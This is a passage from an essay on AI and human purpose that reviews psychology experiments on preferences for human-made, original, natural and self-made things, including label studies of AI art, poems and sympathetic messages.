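It is harder to satisfy people who want to make a difference to someone else. One person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which would give the other a reason to climb it. The reviewer finds this gimmicky and prefers the example of a team whose community cares about the World Cup. Rituals and promises are less contrived. No robot can fast on Yom Kippur for you, and if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do that.

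These last purposes survive because people care who does the thing. An AI that let people stop caring about this, on the grounds that machines do everything better, would remove some of the few purposes people have left.

Hammerton also describes "artificial purpose", tasks and challenges that an AI designs for people. On Bradford's account these can be real achievements, since an AI-made mountain can be just as hard to climb as a natural one. They have a weaker claim to be meaningful on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, which requires a person to be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. People can't meet this requirement if their efforts are entirely redundant. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good would not be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible, but objects that Bostrom neither defends it against rival theories nor says how much pleasure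 would make up for a loss of meaning.

Yudkowsky's example suggests that artificial purposes also need a real chance of failure that the AI won't correct. An AI that designs a challenge can probably predict who will succeed. If it adjusts the difficulty so that everyone wins after a satisfying struggle, it is again making up for what people lack, and their effort no longer affects whether they succeed. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where no rescue is available. The reviewer likes the idea but asks what should happen if a climber dying in a crevasse shouts that he has changed his mind.

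The reviewer also doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could calculate from your genes and training exactly how much you will lift next year, people would learn little from a weightlifting contest. It is some comfort that people still play chess although computers beat everyone, but chess players don't know in advance which of them will win.

### Medical research and parenting

A cancer cure is worth as much to the patient whoever finds it, but a round of golf is pointless for a player if someone else takes the shots. People value most activities partly for the result and partly for the doing. So before an AI takes over an activity, it should consider what would be lost if the result came about another way, and who would lose it.

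Suppose an AI has a cure today that a team of researchers would otherwise find in five years. If it withheld the cure so that they could find it themselves, patients it could have saved would die in the meantime. The researchers do lose something real if the AI releases the cure, but no sensible view of achievement would justify those deaths, and I doubt many researchers would want the AI to wait. They may still want to understand the cure, and the AI can teach them after releasing it.

 

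Some medical research isn't urgent. A historian may want to know how plague spread through a fourteenth-century town, and no patient is waiting for the answer. If she would rather work it out from the parish records herself, the AI has little reason to tell her first. The student's theorem is usually closer to the historian's question than to the search for a cure, although mathematicians differ in how much they care who finds a proof.

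Parenting is more mixed. A parent who wants to watch over a sleeping baby in person should still accept a monitor that would notice if the baby stopped breathing. But a father who reads his daughter a bedtime story is doing more than getting a story read, even if an AI might read it with better voices. She may well want him to be the one who reads it. Here the result depends on who brings it about, because comfort from her father is different to her from comfort in general.

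An AI could also leave all the visible parenting to him and quietly correct each of his mistakes, so that his daughter turned out the same whatever he did. He would then be raising her only in the sense that Yudkowsky's worker earned the million. But the daughter's interests limit how far the AI should hold back for his sake. It should stop him from giving her the wrong dose of medicine, but it could reasonably let him explain death to her clumsily.

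## Experiments with the same object and a different maker

A child who wants her father to read to her cares who the reader is, even if an AI would do the voices better. Psychologists study preferences like hers by showing people the same thing with different accounts of who made it. In *Where does the bias begin?*, 65 people looked at pairs of AI-generated paintings. The researchers labeled one painting in each pair as a person's work and the other as an AI's, then swapped the labels for another group of participants. Every painting appeared equally often under both labels, so differences between the paintings could not explain any preference for those labeled as human work.

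A label effect like this would not show that people ought to prefer human work. It might not even show that they care about human origin, because a label can also change other beliefs. Someone told that an AI painted a picture may assume that it took no effort or that nobody would buy it, and may care more about effort or price than about human origin. Much of the research tries to separate these possibilities.

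### Creative acts and physical contact

In *Art and authenticity* (2012), the Yale psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom tested two explanations for why people value original artworks more than identical duplicates. The first, which is close to Dutton's view of art as performance, is that people value the original as the product of a unique creative act. The second is contagion, the belief that a person's essence passes into the objects they touch. In five experiments, participants read about an original and a duplicate, and the researchers varied the type of object and how each one came about.

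*The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes two of the five experiments. In one, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half of them read that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and they gave the paintings similar values. The other half read that one artist had copied the other's painting, and they valued the copy especially low and the original especially high. Everyone read that only one of each painting existed, so a difference in scarcity can't explain the copy's low value.

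In the other experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture, mostly by hand or mostly with machinery. They valued the sculpture much more highly if the sculptor had worked by hand, especially if he had made only one. Handwork made far less difference to how they valued the furniture.

Newman and Bloom took the sculpture result as evidence of contagion. But a sculptor who works by hand also has more control over the piece and probably puts in more effort, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of touch. And because participants were estimating what the objects were worth, some may have been predicting what collectors would pay.

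Celebrity possessions provide better evidence of contagion, because the celebrities usually didn't make them, so admiration for the owner's skill is unlikely to explain the price. Yirka (2014), in *Researchers find people pay more at auctions if they believe a celebrity*, reports on a later paper in which Newman and Bloom studied real auctions. Items from well-liked people such as John F. Kennedy sold for more if the owner had probably touched them a lot, while the relationship was reversed for the fraudster Bernard Madoff. In a follow-up experiment, people offered substantially less for a well-liked celebrity's sweater if it was going to be sterilized first. Sterilizing a sweater doesn't change who owned it, so people who pay less for a sterilized one seem to want some trace of the owner. The psychologist Bruce Hood also observes that collectors don't want their celebrity keepsakes washed.

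An earlier 2011 study by Newman, Gil Diesendruck and Bloom also favored contagion over the explanations that people want a memento or hope to resell the item. According to Chambers (2025), in *Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?*, another team has designed a partial replication with 1,200 people, several times as many as in the original. The larger sample should give a firmer idea of how reliable the effect is, but it won't settle whether a belief in contagion discredits the preference.

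Young children care about originals too. In 2008, Hood and Bloom used a conjuring trick to convince children that a machine could copy any object. The children were less willing to accept a copy of a toy or blanket they were attached to than a copy of an ordinary favorite toy. They also often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than its copy. Young children know little about the art market, so expected resale value can't fully explain the preference for originals.

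### A mind expressed in an object

Contagion does not explain why the maker's touch matters so much more for a sculpture than for a chair. In *The Mind in the Object*, Kreuzbauer, King and Basu (2015) argue that people value a handmade object highly when it expresses something and its maker controlled how that expression took shape in that particular object. The appeal of handwork can't lie in how well the object works, since a quartz watch keeps better time than the most expensive mechanical one. In six experiments, they varied whether an object was mainly symbolic, useful or attractive, whether a person or a machine made it, and whether its symbolic content came from a person or from software. Their proposed mechanism applied to symbolic objects but not to useful or merely attractive ones.

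Under their theory, using a machine does not by itself make a work less valuable. They discuss *Soda Can*, Robin Antar's marble sculpture of an empty can. Suppose she made three different clay models and had a machine carve each in marble. Each marble would then express something she had decided, and the machine would not reduce its value. If the machine carved all three from a single model, they would repeat the same expression, and people should value them less.

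On this account, a potter could let an AI fire her pots, or even shape them, without losing what buyers value, provided she decided how each one would look. She would lose it if she approved one design and the AI made a thousand pots from it.

The account also suggests another reading of an experiment by Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith. The University of Chicago's press release, *Study finds 'magical contagion' spreads creator's essence to pieces, adding value* (2014), reports that people regarded a copy of a tool as equivalent to the original no matter who made the copy. They regarded a replica of an artwork as similar to the original if the same artist had made it, but not if another artist had. Bartels attributes this difference to the artist's touch, but it could also arise because an artist who repeats her own work is still expressing herself, while another artist who copies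 it is not.

Participants' explanations are consistent with both readings. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* quotes one who complained that a copied painting "wasn't touched by Frederick's hands" and another who wrote, "It is a copy, it has no soul."

### What a copy still provides

People who value an original more than a copy may still value the copy. In *Beliefs about Experiencing and Destroying Art*, Marsh and Hick (2014) asked 62 people to imagine being villains who wanted to stop anyone from ever experiencing a famous work again. Only about a tenth thought that destroying the original *Mona Lisa* would be enough. More than half thought they would also have to destroy every copy and photograph and erase people's memories of it.

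In a second experiment, with 32 people, nearly everyone said that a novel or a song would still exist after the original manuscript was gone. Far fewer said this about a painting or sculpture. Ordinary people seem to draw part of Goodman's distinction between paintings and poems, but they accept experiencing a painting through copies more readily than many philosophers do.

*Is there any (emotional) difference between seeing art in the museum* compared visitors' responses to masterpieces in museums with other people's responses to high-quality digital replicas in a laboratory. Ratings for liking, beauty and meaning were generally higher in the museum, but the differences were negligible to small, and the setting may have caused some of them. If a fire destroyed a museum's art and an AI made perfect replicas, visitors might still get most of the experience they came for, though people would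 still consider the originals lost.

### Originals in the United States and India

Most of this research comes from the United States and Europe. *Individualism and the Extended-Self* (Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues, 2014) compared 241 online participants from the United States and India. Each participant imagined that physicists had built a machine that could copy any object exactly, and then valued one original and its copy. The original was a famous artist's painting, a sweater that had belonged to Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine estimated price, wish to own the object and belief that it belongs in a museum.

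| Object | US: original | US: copy | India: original | India: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

American and Indian participants both strongly preferred the original bone and rock, with no reliable difference between the countries. Americans had a much stronger preference than Indians for the original painting and sweater, which are valuable because of a particular person. Indian participants' preference for the original sweater was small enough to be due to chance. The countries differed over the painting mostly because Indian participants valued the copy more than Americans did.

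Indian participants may not have cared about an American president, so in a second experiment with 609 people, the sweater belonged to each participant's favorite living celebrity. Indian participants now valued the original sweater more than the copy, but the gap was still larger among Americans.

Gjersoe and colleagues attribute this to Americans caring more about individuality, and therefore about objects connected with unique individuals. That is plausible, but they did not measure how individualistic their participants were, and the two groups of online workers may differ in many other ways. They doubt that Indians are less sensitive to contagion, since other studies found stronger beliefs about contamination in India than in the United States. If they are right, believing in contagion isn't enough to make someone prize a relic, because the person also has to care about whoever touched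 it.

An AI trained mainly on American reactions could therefore overestimate how much an Indian family would mind a copied heirloom. It would be less likely to misjudge reactions to fossils, because both groups cared about a fossil's history to a similar degree.

### Labels on pictures, music and stories

Experiments with AI labels test the effect of human origin more simply, because they often don't involve both an original and a copy. De Rooij's *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art* combined the results of many such experiments. Knowing that AI had helped to make a picture had a small negative effect on how people perceived it (six studies) and on their emotions and evaluations (27 studies). The effect on knowledge and meaning was moderate (26 studies). AI labels therefore seem to affect the meaning people find in a picture more than how it looks to them.

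The bias seemed particularly strong in online studies, according to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, so these averages may overstate the bias in a gallery. De Rooij plans to test this in galleries and museums.

*Defending humankind* (Millet and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,708 people. Participants liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made, because they found it less creative and therefore felt less awe. The bias was stronger among people who believed that only humans are creative.

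With music, the effect depends on the genre. In *AI composer bias* (2023), Daniel Shank and colleagues told people that either an AI or a human had composed the music they were hearing. The label made no difference to how much people liked electronic music, but they liked classical music less if they thought an AI had composed it. Listeners may mind an AI composer mainly in genres where they expect a human one.

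Two experiments with short texts had different results. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. Labels shifted people's judgments in favor of the supposedly human text by 13.7 percentage points, a fairly small effect. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a story of about 200 words, labeled as human-written, labeled as AI-written or with no author named. The labels had no reliable effect on how creative, enjoyable or original people found the story, or on whether they would recommend it. But with about 85 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Haverals found.

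Todasco and Cesare also found that people enjoyed a story more if they thought more effort had gone into it, even when it was labeled as AI-written. So part of what looks like a preference for human authors may be a preference for effort. People who liked AI more in general were more willing to recommend the AI-labeled stories, so people differed in ways the average doesn't show.

Haverals gave the same task to AI models, and the labels shifted their judgments by 34.3 points, about two and a half times as much as they shifted people's. He suggests that the models absorbed the bias from human culture during training. Developers who use AI models to predict what people will like might therefore overestimate how much readers would dislike an AI-written story.

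### Whether the label raises human work or lowers AI work

A gap in ratings between work labeled as human-made and the same work labeled as AI-made could mean that people mark AI work down, mark human work up, or both. Researchers can add a group that sees no label, but people in that group will guess who or what made the work, so their ratings aren't a neutral baseline.

Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar found in 2023 that people devalued art labelled as AI-made even when they said they could not tell it from human art. Comparing human art with AI art also made the human art seem more creative. Other experiments have found a bias mainly when people see the two kinds together, and have traced it to higher ratings for the human work. Similarly, in the experiment with paintings of a covered bridge, the first painting gained value when people believed that someone had copied it.

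If comparison is an important cause, a large increase in the number of AI pictures might make people value human ones more. If a museum labels its AI pictures, hanging them in a separate room might also reduce the harm the labels do to their reputation.

### Sympathetic messages

People may want a picture to come from a person, but they have a stronger reason to want sympathy to come from one. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received a sympathetic reply. An AI had written all the replies, but the researchers attributed some to a person. Participants found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them.

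The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care. This makes sense because practical advice can be equally good whoever gives it, but "I feel for you" is true only if the speaker does. A reader can therefore discount such words from an AI that feels nothing without misjudging the text.

Rubin and colleagues found that people got more comfort from an AI's words when they believed a person had written them. But some participants suspected, without prompting, that a person had used AI to write the reply, and they found it less empathic and supportive. Secretly using AI to write condolences might comfort some people, but it would also give people reason to suspect every condolence letter, including the ones that friends really wrote.

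### Guessing who made a favorite picture

Outside experiments, pictures often have no label, and people have to guess who made them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, studied these guesses using an "AI Art Turing Test" that Scott Alexander ran on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in 2024. In the test, 11,123 people tried to tell 24 pictures by human artists from 26 generated by AI. The median score was 60 percent, only a little better than chance. Afterwards, Alexander asked them to name their favorite picture.

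Of the 9,152 people who named a favorite picture and had guessed who made it, 76.6 percent thought it was human-made, compared with 54.6 percent of other respondents judging the same pictures. Chen and colleagues adjusted for differences in how often each person guessed "human" and how often each picture was judged human-made. People were still 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made when it was their favorite.

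The gap appeared for all 50 pictures, ranging from 5 to 38 points. For example, 22 percent of fans of the AI-generated *Ancient Gate* thought a human had made it, compared with 9 percent of other respondents. The gap was almost the same for AI-made favorites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4), so people were not simply recognizing good human work. AI pictures made up 55.6 percent of favorites, slightly more than their share.

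Chen and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap. Comparing favorites only with similar-looking pictures still left a gap of about 20 points, so it can't be fully explained by lovers of classical painting calling every classical-looking picture human. People who had never seen any of the pictures before showed a gap of 22.6 points, so the gap did not depend on remembering famous paintings. People who looked for technical errors such as malformed hands showed as large a gap as those who said they judged good art to be human. The gap was much smaller, at 7.4 points, among the 63 people who called AI art their job or greatest passion, but that group is too small to show much.

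Respondents also gave their opinion of AI art "on an artistic level", from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive).

| Opinion of AI art | Had an AI-made favorite | Share of these who thought a human made it | Gap between favorites and other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 80% | 24.8 points |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 24.7 points |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 22.4 points |
| 4 | 60% | 64% | 21.0 points |
| 5 | 60% | 56% | 16.6 points |

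In the most negative group, 37 percent of people chose an AI-made favorite and believed that a human had made it. This is a fair counterexample to the view that AI pictures are always ugly, but it is consistent with wanting pictures to come from people. Someone with that preference can love a picture she believes a person painted and be sorry to learn otherwise, as Elliot was about his mountain ash trees. The survey did not separate these two objections, so the result does not show that the group's dislike was prejudice.

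The respondents were readers of one blog who chose to take the test, and Alexander had left out AI pictures with obvious defects. The exact percentages may not hold for the general public or for the pictures people usually see online.

### Poems, and four explanations

People in the picture test named their favorite only after making all their guesses, so they might have picked it from the pictures they already thought humans had made. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalyzed a poetry experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024), in which people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. The experiment used five poems by poets including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in the style of other poets. The 230 people who had to guess were right 47.3 percent of the time. They rated the AI's poems higher, at 5.30 out of 7 against 4.18 for the human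 poems, and more often thought a human had written them.

Even so, for each extra point a person gave a poem, the chance that they would say a human wrote it was 11.5 percentage points higher. This was equally true of the AI's poems and the poets'. In this set, a high rating was a sign that the AI had written the poem, but readers took it as a sign of a human author.

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for the link between liking and believed human origin. One is that the belief causes the liking, as it does in the label experiments. In the poetry experiment, some participants were told who supposedly wrote the poems, and they rated them 0.81 points higher when the label named a poet rather than an AI. Those who guessed for themselves rated poems they thought were human 0.89 points higher, a similar difference. The named poets' reputations probably account for some of the label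 effect, though. The idea that belief causes liking also fits the picture test, where the gap was largest among people with the lowest opinion of AI art.

Liking a work may instead lead people to believe that a human made it. People who think that art needs a mind with feelings may reason that such a mind must have written a poem that moves them, and some said so. When people explained a guess by mentioning a poem's beauty, emotion or meaning, they had guessed "human" 90 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when they called the poem generic or soulless. But fewer than one in ten explanations for the poems mentioned such merits, and fewer than one in fifty did for the pictures. The gap of 16.6 points among the biggest admirers of AI art also suggests that aversion to AI is not the only cause, although people can admire AI art and still prefer human work.

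Something else about the work could produce both reactions. For example, a viewer who senses intention in a picture, rightly or wrongly, may like it more and also think a person made it. Or people may want their answers to agree. An older experiment by Rebecca Chamberlain and colleagues, with 65 people, found the link whether participants rated the images first or guessed their origin first, as would be expected if they wanted to be consistent.

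Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment to distinguish between the first two explanations. Researchers could put people in a good mood, then tell some of them that the mood might be affecting their enjoyment of a picture. If people treat enjoyment as evidence of a human maker, this should weaken the link between enjoying the picture and believing a human made it, but it should make little difference if the belief produces the enjoyment.

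If believing that a person made a picture increases enjoyment, an AI that posts pictures without saying who made them can please people more by letting them think a person did. If enjoyment leads to the belief, people will mistake the AI's best pictures for human work even without a false label, and those who like them most will be the most likely to do so. Either way, to respect a preference for human work, the AI has to tell viewers that it made the pictures, because it can't rely on them to notice.

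## Experiments on natural origin and on doing things oneself

People often like a picture more when they think a person made it, but many want as little human involvement as possible in their food. They may prefer natural food only because they expect it to be healthier, in which case an AI could satisfy them with artificial food that is equally healthy. Experimenters have tested this by removing the practical advantages of natural things and checking whether people still prefer them. Others have similarly tested whether people want to decide and make things for themselves even when they gain nothing by it.

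### Natural and artificial versions of the same thing

The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues studied preferences between natural and artificial versions of foods and medicines, first in undergraduates and then in a representative sample of American adults. People who preferred the natural version often said that it was healthier. The researchers then told them to assume that the two versions were equally healthy, or equally effective for medicines, and the great majority of this group still preferred the natural one. A majority of the same group did so even when told that the two were chemically identical.

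Rozin distinguishes instrumental reasons for preferring natural things, such as health and taste, from ideational ones, such as the belief that natural things are morally or aesthetically better in themselves. When he challenged people's instrumental reasons, many said instead that natural was "just better".

However, Meng Li and Gretchen Chapman reported in 2012 that most Americans who were told two foods were identical did not believe it. Someone who suspects that a laboratory always leaves something in the food still has a practical reason to choose the natural version, so Rozin's results probably overstate how many people value natural origin for its own sake. Li and Chapman also point out that the two kinds of reason can reinforce each other. A person who reveres nature may readily believe that natural food is safe, and most of their participants did think it was safer, healthier and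 tastier.

PsyPost reports that Brian Meier and his colleagues gave people a choice between real products. In one experiment, 84 percent of volunteers chose and ate the chocolate described as having natural cocoa. In another, on and around a university campus, 66 percent of 200 passersby chose a sticker with natural ink over one with synthetic ink. Concern about health is unlikely to explain the sticker result, since the stickers weren't food. But both stickers were free, so even a slight preference could have decided the choice.

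The preference appears in childhood. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Natural foods appeal to children, study finds*, researchers told 137 children aged six to ten that one apple came from a farm, another from a laboratory, and a third from a tree growing inside a laboratory. The children tended to prefer food they thought was natural, but they also expected it to be tastier and safer.

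Some of those beliefs seem to belong to a general view that nature is kind. In a more recent survey of 301 American adults, 85 percent leaned towards this view on a 24-item scale. People who had been through a natural disaster, or whose friends or relatives had, leaned towards it as much as everyone else. But a disaster is not evidence about natural foods or drugs, and more relevant information does have an effect. Meier and a colleague weakened people's preference for natural drugs by telling them about the drugs' relatively poor safety. An AI could honestly do the same, but this would correct only the practical part of the preference.

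Many Americans, and a substantial majority of people in France and Germany, oppose genetically engineered food and say they would do so whatever its risks and benefits. Some researchers have raised serious doubts about whether people mean this literally. Respondents might say that risk is irrelevant mainly to express how strongly they object.

### Food and medicine

*Consumers Prefer “Natural” More for Preventatives Than for Curatives* (Scott, Rozin and Small, 2020) proposes a reason why people want natural food more than natural medicine. People think natural products are safer but weaker. They care more about safety when they are trying to stay well and more about strength when they are already ill, so the same person may want a natural product to prevent an illness and a synthetic one to cure it. According to WashU (2026), consumers are more inclined to choose an "unnatural" medicine,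 such as insulin or an antibiotic, when they need to treat a disease.

Scott and colleagues tested this by describing the natural product as riskier and more potent than the synthetic one. The pattern reversed, and people now preferred the natural product more strongly as a cure. So the contrast between food and medicine seems to come mainly from beliefs about what the products do. But people could also have a weaker preference for natural origin that applies equally to food and medicine, so these beliefs may not explain the whole preference for natural things.

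People set aside the preference for natural things, whatever its basis, when enough is at stake. If an AI designed a synthetic drug for a dangerous infection, patients probably wouldn't object much to its being unnatural. They might object more to a synthetic vitamin designed by an AI, even if it was just as safe.

### Putting back what someone has taken out

In *The Meaning of "Natural"* (Rozin, 2005), students and people from the Philadelphia jury pool rated how natural things were before and after people had altered them. What people had done to a thing affected the ratings more than what it ended up containing. Participants rated a cocker spaniel as only modestly less natural than a wolf, despite thousands of years of breeding. Changing a single gene, which might leave an animal looking the same, made it seem far less natural. However, a later study in two cultures found that content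 mattered at least as much as process. Its participants judged genetically modified foods differently depending on whether the added gene came from a closely related species.

A small experiment at Philadelphia's main train station separated process from content more cleanly. The researchers described spring water whose natural minerals had been removed and then put back, and water to which minerals had been added and then removed. They also described organic tomato paste that had a little sugar added and then removed, or removed and then put back. In each case the final product had the same content as the original. Ninety-seven people rated the water and 99 rated the tomato paste, on scales from 0 to 100.

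| Product | Fall in naturalness | Fall in acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Spring water | 29 to 31 points | 5 to 8 points |
| Tomato paste | 20 to 21 points | 15 to 16 points |

People even rated the product with the original content as slightly less natural than the halfway version, which had different content but had gone through only one round of processing. This happened in all four comparisons, although two of the differences did not meet the researchers' standard for a reliable result.

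The restored water is comparable, on a small scale, to the dunes that a mining company digs up and restores. Elliot's claim that restoration cannot bring back naturalness fits how these travelers used the word. But the restored water lost about 30 points of naturalness and only a few points of acceptability, so people can agree that something has become less natural without minding much. Anyone who used ratings of naturalness to estimate how much people would miss a natural valley could be badly wrong.

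Even here, some participants may not have thought the two products were identical. Rozin himself suggests that contagion is involved, and that people think contact with something unnatural leaves a permanent trace. On that view, the tomato paste still contains something from the processing. Participants also rated the original and processed versions together, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference.

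### From food to landscapes

Findings about food may not apply to landscapes. *Challenging the Biomimetic Promise*, a paper on buildings that imitate living things, notes that research on the preference for natural things has concentrated on products that people eat or put on their bodies. Where researchers studied environments, the more natural ones usually also looked, sounded or smelled different. Someone who prefers a wood to a car park may therefore be responding to the birdsong, which an AI could supply, rather than to the wood's natural origin.

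Research on injuries and disasters avoids this problem. There is some evidence that people would rather be injured by lightning than suffer the same injury from a fallen power line. They also judge a disaster with human causes to be worse than a natural one with the same consequences. Taste and health can't explain these answers, but blame might, because somebody may have failed to maintain the power line, whereas nobody is at fault for lightning.

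To test Elliot's view directly, researchers would show everyone the same photographs of a valley and tell some that it had never been mined and others that a company had mined and rebuilt it. They could tell a third group that people had rebuilt the valley after a landslide. If this group valued the valley as little as the group told about the mine, anger at the company could not explain the low value. Researchers would also need to ask what people would give up for the original. Diamond buyers already face a similar choice, because laboratories can grow real diamonds.

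### Giving up money to keep a decision

People may want to make their own decisions because they expect to decide better than anyone else would. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) introduces a way to test whether they also value deciding for its own sake, by measuring what they give up to keep a decision in their own hands. The paper uses "intrinsic" for what philosophers would call final value.

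A participant starts with the right to choose a project that pays both her and a partner. Whoever makes the choice can put in costly effort to raise the chance of success. The participant states the minimum effort her partner must put in for her to hand over the decision. At exactly that level of effort, keeping the decision and handing it over should be equally attractive to her.

Each of these options is a lottery with known chances of known payments to her and her partner. In the second part of the experiment, the researchers show her the two lotteries again, with no decision attached, and measure how much guaranteed money each is worth to her. If she cared only about the payments, both would be worth the same. Suppose the lottery from handing over the decision is worth $12 to her and the lottery from keeping it is worth $10. She had treated the two as equal when the second came with the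 decision, so making the decision herself must have been worth $2 to her.

A large majority of participants valued the decision itself in this way. This is much stronger evidence than a survey answer, because participants gave up real expected earnings. The method also removes practical advantages better than Rozin's, since participants don't have to believe an unlikely claim that two products are identical. Someone who dislikes risk, or who cares how much her partner earns, will bring the same attitude to both lotteries, so these attitudes should roughly cancel out. Mistakes might not cancel out, because a participant who demanded too much effort from her partner after misjudging the odds would appear to value control.

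How much people value keeping control of a decision also depends on the setting. In a later experiment, teams that reached agreement smoothly valued this much less than individuals did, and often put no detectable value on it. Teams that quarreled valued it very highly.

In these experiments, people could keep a decision or hand it to another person, and they may feel differently about handing one to an AI. Making decisions about a piece of work is also different from doing it. If an AI drafted every chapter of a family's history and asked the relatives to approve it, they would keep every decision but would not have written the book. Bartling and colleagues' result is a good reason for an AI to ask before acting, but it doesn't show that the family would rather write the book than approve a draft.

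### Valuing what one has built

*The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012) tested doing things oneself more directly, by having people make something. Of 52 students, some assembled a plain black IKEA storage box and the others inspected one that was already assembled. The builders bid an average of 78 cents for the box, 63 percent more than the 48 cents the others bid. Students were bidding real money, since anyone whose bid matched or beat a randomly drawn price had to buy the box at that price.

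Everyone assembled the same box from the same instructions, so nobody could tailor it to their own taste. The box was also dull and had little value for showing off. Building it therefore had very small practical advantages, though a builder might have felt surer that the box was sound.

In a second experiment, students folded paper frogs and cranes. They bid an average of 23 cents for their own, while other students bid 5 cents for them. Bids for frogs and cranes folded by experts averaged 27 cents, so the beginners valued their own work almost as highly as other people valued an expert's.

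Part of the extra value people place on their own work seems to be a mistake. Norton and colleagues asked another 14 students to fold cranes, bid on them, and guess what the average student would bid. They bid 19 cents on average and guessed 21. Unlike the father who treasures his daughter's wobbly table, these students seem to have thought that strangers would want their work too. The estimate is rough with only 14 people, but it suggests that an AI should not take people's valuation of their own work entirely at face value.

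The effect depended on finishing the task. In a third experiment, 118 students worked in pairs with Lego sets of 10 to 12 pieces. Some received a pre-built set, some built one, and some built one and then took it apart. Each student bid on their own set and their partner's.

| What the student did | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received it already built | $0.32 | $0.26 |
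| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only the students who built a set and left it standing bid reliably more for their own. Those who took theirs apart had handled it for longer, so handling alone doesn't explain the higher bids. In a fourth experiment, with 39 people, those who finished building an IKEA box bid $1.46 for it on average, while those the researchers stopped two steps before the end bid $0.59. An unfinished box is a slightly worse product, but finishing it would have taken little effort.

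All these objects were cheap and most of the participants were students, so the experiments don't show whether a family would feel the same about a book that took them a year. The effect also appeared after very little work. On Bradford's theory an achievement has to be difficult, and clicking a dozen Lego pieces together isn't, so the IKEA effect is poor evidence that people value achievement in her sense.

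This makes the effect easy to exploit. Norton and colleagues retell the story of instant cake mixes, which American housewives of the 1950s resisted at first because the mixes made baking too easy. Manufacturers changed the recipe so that the cook had to add an egg, and sales improved, though probably for several reasons. An AI could write a family's history and leave the relatives to fill in a few dates, and they might become almost as fond of the book as if they had written it. Relatives who had wanted to write it themselves would find it unusually hard to recognize the book as a substitute.

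### Motivation after working with AI

The psychologists Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and their colleagues ran four experiments with more than 3,500 people to study the effects of using AI at work. Some participants used ChatGPT for a first task, such as writing an email or a performance review, and then did a second task alone, while others did both tasks without help (Braun 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

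The AI improved the first piece of work. Performance reviews were longer and more analytical, and emails were warmer. *Research* (2025, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership), the researchers' own summary, reports that when people then had to work alone, their motivation fell by an average of 11 percent and their boredom rose by an average of 20 percent. The feelings of those who had worked alone throughout stayed fairly steady.

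The researchers suggest that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most interesting, leaving people feeling disconnected from the work. This would fit the idea that people value doing things themselves, except that the slump came when they went back to working without AI. Perhaps writing an email alone is tedious once you have seen ChatGPT do it in seconds, much as washing dishes by hand is more annoying for someone who has owned a dishwasher.

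The results on control also complicate the researchers' explanation. People felt less in control while using AI. They regained that feeling when they worked alone, but their motivation still fell, so feeling in control is not enough to make work enjoyable.

These experiments measured how people felt. They were not designed to remove the practical advantages of AI, and nobody had to give up money or quality to work alone. They are better evidence about how a wish to do things oneself might fade. If each use of AI makes unaided work a little duller, people may choose AI more and more often without deciding that they no longer care about writing their own letters. But the experiments covered only two tasks in a row, so they can't show whether the boredom builds up over months or wears off within a day.

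*Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* describes several studies in which AI help increased motivation. In one, Iranian students of English who had help from ChatGPT became more accurate writers and more motivated learners than a comparison group. In another, Chinese university students who used language-learning apps for eight weeks felt more in control and less anxious. These students were using AI to learn a skill, whereas the participants who used ChatGPT for an email mostly just needed the email.

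It also matters which part of the work people keep. According to *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, giving people a passive role in the early, creative stage of a task can lower both their satisfaction and the quality of the result, and the effect may be larger for stronger writers. Because satisfaction and quality can fall together, the writers may have been dissatisfied with the weaker text rather than with their smaller role. Either way, a family that wants help with its history should choose which stories to tell and let the AI correct the grammar.

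## What people say and what they pay for

Most of the experiments on labels and unaided work involved little or no money, and many participants were students. National surveys can measure what limits people want on AI, but respondents don't have to give anything up.

### Jobs that people want to keep human

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, each person rated a sample of occupations twice, first assuming AI as it was in 2025 and then imagining an AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The public supported automating 30 percent of the occupations in the first case and 58 percent in the second. Much of the resistance to AI therefore seems to come from doubts about how well it would work.

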